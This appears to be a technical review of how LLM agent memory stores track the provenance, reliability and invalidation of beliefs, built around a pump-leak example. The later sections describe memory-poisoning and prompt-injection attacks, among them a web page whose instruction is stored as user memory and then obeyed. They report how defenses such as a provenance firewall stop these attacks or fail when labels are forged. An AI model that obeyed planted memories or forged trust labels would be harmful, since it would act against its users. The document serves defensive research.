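Some stores attach a probability to each conclusion and update it as records arrive, which in principle keeps doubt visible. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out. If the agent stores "the service failed", it stops trying and never finds out that the service was only limiting its requests. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, each with a probability. In simulated household tasks, an agent with this memory succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 29%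 for a version that stored single conclusions.

BeliefMem combines supporting evidence with a formula called Noisy-OR:

new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability) × (1 − strength of the new evidence)

The result can't exceed 99%. Noisy-OR fits cases where several causes could each produce an effect. It assumes that the causes act independently and has no term for a shared origin. If BeliefMem took in the four items about pump 3 as separate observations, each with a strength of 0.8, its probability of a leak would rise from 80% after the first item to 96% after the second, and would reach the 99% limit at the third.

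BeliefMem's rule for contradictions makes copies more dangerous, because one stale copy can override a newer observation. When an observation supports a competing conclusion, the probability of the old one falls to 25%, however high it was. If a technician inspects the pump and finds no leak, the probability of a leak drops to 25%. If the agent then rereads its old ticket and treats it as a new observation of strength 0.8, the probability of a leak returns to 85% and that of "no leak" falls to 25%.

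Liao and colleagues describe the stored numbers as confidence scores for ranking, not calibrated probabilities. A language model estimates the strength of each piece of evidence. A developer could keep the list of alternatives, which is the useful part of the design, and allow an update only when a record has a root that the conclusion doesn't already have.

A memory store that uses Bayes's theorem can still count copies of one signal as independent evidence. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a store that assigns a reliability r to each observation. If a fact has two possible values, an observation multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). For a reliability of 0.8 that is 4, so four copies of one signal again produce odds of 256 to 1.

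In simulations, Nous resisted 50 false reports from a source rated 0.2 when four trusted reports contradicted them. The protection failed once the source's rating rose above about 0.55. At a rating of 0.5, a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so repeating it changes nothing. At 0.6, each repetition multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 50 of them multiply the odds by more than 600 million. Nous doesn't detect that the reports are copies, so its protection depends on giving the source a low rating.

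*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that a stored lesson will help with the current task. It represents this chance with a Beta distribution, which can distinguish a lesson that worked in its only attempt from one that worked 97 times in 100. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimated success rates would be 67% and 96%, with much less uncertainty about the second. A trained model predicts the distribution for each task and then learns from the outcome.

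This system, BEAM, gets its evidence from outside the store, from whether the task succeeds or fails. But it estimates how useful a note is, and usefulness is little guide to truth because even a false note can be useful, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether pump 3 leaks. Copies can also distort the estimate. BEAM measures each lesson's contribution by rerunning the task without that lesson, and if a copy remains, the result may not change. Its training also rewards narrower estimates without checking whether the examples behind them are independent.

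### Withdrawing a conclusion when its support fails

Counting roots when the agent asks a question isn't enough if a root later turns out to be wrong. If a technician discovers that the leak sensor had a broken wire on Monday, the software should withdraw the signal and everything that depends on it.

Truth maintenance systems have recorded the reasons for beliefs since Jon Doyle described one in 1979. The system stores each belief with one or more justifications, each listing other beliefs. It accepts a belief if it accepts all the beliefs in at least one justification and the chain of reasons doesn't lead back to the belief itself.

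The ban on circular reasons matters for agents. If the agent reads its ticket on Thursday and adds to Monday's note that the ticket confirms the leak, the note then has two justifications, the signal and the ticket. When the signal is retracted, the note still seems to be supported by the ticket, which is supported by the summary, which is supported by the note. These reasons form a loop with no observation in it, so Doyle's system would withdraw all three items.

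Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. This lets the system keep several possible situations at once, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACMI*. A ticket that either the signal or an inspection can support, with the provenance s + t, has two such sets and still has support if one is lost.

*I accidentally turned LLM memory into program analysis* (Zomer, 2026) applies the idea to searching software for security flaws. Zomer's agents kept reasoning from observations that had turned out to be false. In Zomer's program, Lemmalog, a language model turns its findings into simple facts, and a logic engine derives conclusions from them. When a fact changes, the engine removes the conclusions that depended on it, unless they can still be derived another way. Users can also trace a conclusion back to the observations behind it.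 The engine can't check whether the model extracted the original facts correctly.

The PACMI system is closer to an ordinary notes file. It keeps old records but labels each one active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney address becomes superseded and restaurant tips based on it need verification, but the agent can still say where the user used to live. On 300 test questions, PACMI gave 3 wrong answers, compared with 11 when it didn't pass changes on to dependent records. The difference could be due to chance, and people had supplied the dependency links in advance. PACMI also marks every dependent record it reaches, even one that another observation still supports.

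Marking a record as invalid has no effect if the store keeps returning it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) loaded a withdrawn policy and its replacement into five memory systems and asked an ordinary question. Two systems returned both versions and always ranked the withdrawn one higher. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The study proposes a guard that checks each record's validity whenever an agent reads it.

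Stores that only add records have a similar problem. In tests of agents that use tools, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that retrieval returned old and new values together, and the agent averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. For facts that change, such as addresses and schedules, it provisionally recommends stores that overwrite outdated values. A store that keeps old records but hides them from ordinary searches should have the same benefit without losing the history.

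### When the failure and the conclusion are far apart

The message that invalidates a record often doesn't mention that record. A log entry about the sensor's broken wire mentions the sensor but not the ticket. On Thursday, a search for "pump 3 leak" finds the ticket but may miss the log entry, and even a careful reading of the ticket wouldn't show that it has lost its basis.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this problem and a system, Tether, to solve it. In one example, an assistant checks a software library and records that it passed. The library depends on a component signed with a key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. The record of the passed check was accurate when the assistant wrote it, but it is now misleading.

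Tether has a model record which versions of which components each verdict depends on. The model does this when the agent reaches the verdict, because the dependencies are visible then, even if a later failure is far away. Before the agent reads a verdict, ordinary code follows those links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on has failed or has a newer version, the code shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

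The main test had 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 items. All the methods in the table used the same conversations and the same model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

| Method | Published items whose failure lay upstream | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fact memory | 62% | 0.27 |
| Distrust every earlier verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

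The percentages cover the 1,364 items that depended on something that had failed. Tether published four of them, and the fact memory published 844. Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

The agent never sees Tether's links. When it was shown the records behind each verdict and had to draw the conclusion itself, it published 2.6% of the failing items and used 55% more tokens. That is still far better than plain memory, but it supports doing this step in code, which takes only 0.07 milliseconds per request.

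Tether's weakness is its reliance on a model to write the links. When users stated a dependency and the check in separate sessions, the model recorded fewer links, and the share of failing items that the agent published rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on which session came first. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the share was 30% even when users stated the two together. Deleting 5% of the links at random led the agent to publish 5.8% of the failing items, and deleting 20% led it to publish 21.2%.

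A log of what the model read can't simply replace these links. *MemShift* (2026) found that such a log only approximates the set of sources a derived record depends on.

Tether also assumes that a verdict needs all its supports. This is true of "pump 3 is safe to restart", which fails if either the seal or the valve is faulty, but not of "pump 3 leaks", which either the sensor or an inspection can support on its own. A plant's software would need to distinguish between these two kinds of claim.

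An agent can avoid much of this work by rereading the sources. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared rereading with using stored memory on hospital records after someone had withdrawn or replaced a document. On short records, every kind of memory used at least twice as many tokens as rereading everything. On records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens overall than full rereading after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the model had cut its extracted facts short. Rereading only the relevant sources used the fewest tokens at every length. If the maintenance agent can find the sensor log for pump 3 using few tokens, it may not need to maintain a stored conclusion about the leak.

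### Authority and the least trusted source

A record can be good evidence without authorising an action. Even if ten sensors show a leak, an engineer may still need to approve a shutdown. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, a program that enforces this kind of limit.

They want to stop a summary from promoting its sources. For example, a web page tells an agent to resume a certain workflow in future, and the agent stores this as "user workflow memory". Later the agent follows it as though it were the user's own instruction. The firewall's rule is

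authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority of any source that supports it

It ranks sources in six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user confirmed and system. Each memory has six fields: its content, source, trust level and risk labels, how the agent transformed it, and whether it came from outside material.

When the agent proposes an action, the firewall finds the memories that supply the action's details, such as an account number or a web address. It then compares the lowest trust level among those memories with a fixed minimum.

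| Proposed action | Minimum authority |
|---|---|
| Read something | External |
| Navigate to a page | User history |
| Change something, make a purchase or change a password | User confirmed |

If the firewall can't determine which of several memories supports the action, it bases its decision on the least trusted one. A confirmed memory about one account therefore can't authorize a payment to another.

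In one set of tests, 28 of 30 attacks succeeded without a defense. The firewall stopped all 30 and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. A filter that looked for suspicious content let 20% of the attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate actions. A gate without reliable information about sources blocked all the attacks and all the legitimate actions.

The perfect score follows largely from the design. The attacks came correctly labelled as external, the legitimate actions came with recorded confirmations, and the program compared the two. The researchers' tests with damaged labels are more informative, because they show how much the firewall's reliability depends on its labels. With 20% of the source labels missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks succeed, and lowering 10% of the risk labels let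 11.2% succeed.

The rule resembles one from Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of computer integrity, which assigns integrity levels to both programs and data. Under Biba's strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. Under the looser low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read.

If the low-water-mark policy applied to a whole session, an agent would soon be unable to do much. After it read one web page, everything it wrote would count as external, including a note about a direct order from an engineer. Xu, Xiao and colleagues apply their rule to each claim separately, which avoids this problem if the software can identify the sources that support each claim. Information-flow control, the wider field that grew from such models, attaches labels to data and carries them through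 each computation. Several recent defenses do this for an agent within a single run. The firewall also keeps the label when the agent stores a memory and reads it in a later session.

At the plant, the sensor would count as a trusted tool. The note, the summary and the ticket would inherit that level, so none of them could authorize a shutdown, however many copies the agent made. The rule doesn't need a separate level for the agent's own writing, because a self-authored record never ranks above what it was based on.

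### Who writes the tags

All of these programs need tags that the model can't write. In the firewall, the source label comes from the channel the information arrived through, the confirmation from a recorded click in the user interface, and the risk label from the tool's definition. The firewall ignores the phrase "user-confirmed" if it appears in the memory's text. *MemTX* (2026), which controls when an agent may act on a stored belief, likewise offers the agent no tool with a setting for the trust level, so the agent can't lower the requirements for its own actions.

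A record's own text can't show that the record is reliable, because a writer can add "verified by the engineer" as easily to a false record as to a true one. If the phrase is equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is 1. Singh had a model rate claims by how reliable they sounded. False claims in an authoritative style scored 0.96 on average, and hedged ones scored 0.25. Singh's store therefore takes the lower of two ratings, one for the channel and one for the wording, so confident wording can't raise trust in a claim above the channel's rating, though cautious wording can lower it.

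An honest agent needs the same restriction, because it can write "we decided" about a suggestion that nobody accepted. Attackers can also forge an agent's earlier conclusions and plant them in its memory.

Labels based on the channel fail if a trusted tool passes on untrusted material. When Singh sent false claims through such a tool, the attack succeeded every time, and it failed again only when the claim kept its original source's label. Singh didn't build a general way to carry labels through other tools and calls this the hard part of the defense. The maintenance system is also a trusted tool, so a ticket that comes back through it would get the system's trust level unless the software kept a record that the agent had filed it.

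*MemLineage* (2026) uses cryptography to protect each memory's trust label from later changes. It also records how the agent derived the memory and refuses sensitive actions that rest on untrusted material. In its tests, this stopped every attack in three simulated settings and added less than a millisecond to each operation. But a signature shows only who made a tag and that nobody has changed it. If the software wrongly attributes a ticket the agent wrote to an engineer and signs the tag, the mistake becomes harder to correct.

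### How a record regains its standing

Rules that always follow the least trusted source can discard good information. In Singh's tests, true corrections that arrived through a channel rated 0.3 lowered accuracy from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the setting with the most conflicting reports. Part of the drop occurs because, when a fact has two possible values, a reliability below 0.5 makes a report count as evidence against its own claim. A developer who only wants to ignore a doubtful source can rate it at 0.5.

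The least-trust rule can also penalize agreement. If an engineer confirms a setting and a web page recommends the same one, a program that lists both as support would reduce the claim's authority to that of the web page. Provenance polynomials suggest using the lowest authority when a claim needs all its sources together and the highest when each would be enough alone, so the engineer's confirmation would keep its full weight. But when a model has written the claim, software often can't tell which case applies, and wrongly treating each source as enough alone would let an untrusted source through.

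*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about updates to a store. Requiring approval for everything an update depends on prevents damage but can hold back useful updates. Rechecking the remaining support can release some of them, but this requires more searching and checking.

MemTX allows for this by distinguishing quarantined records, which failed a check but may pass a later one, from revoked records, which can never return. Tether is stricter and withdraws a verdict whenever a component has a newer version, even if the old version still works. A fresh check that passes doesn't clear the warning, so the agent has to check again every time it needs that verdict. In the main test, this affected 9.6% of the records that were still correct.

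A plant could avoid this problem by adding each new inspection to the claim's roots. When a technician finds pump 3 dripping on Friday, the claim stands even if the sensor was broken on Monday. The old note keeps its original tag. Rereading the notes adds no root, so it can't restore a withdrawn claim.

A person's confirmation also needs limits. In the firewall, a confirmation can raise a record's authority only for the same user, target, kind of risk and scope, and the scope can include an expiry date or a spending limit. For example, an engineer's approval to shut down pump 3 on Friday does not cover shutting down pump 4, or shutting down pump 3 again after the repair.

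Software should also store permission separately from evidence. Suppose the agent shows the engineer its summary and asks, "Pump 3 is leaking. Shut it down?" Clicking "Yes" authorizes the shutdown, but the engineer may have relied entirely on the summary. Unless she looked at the pump or had other information, her approval adds no root observation, and the agent should be no more than 80% confident that the pump leaks.
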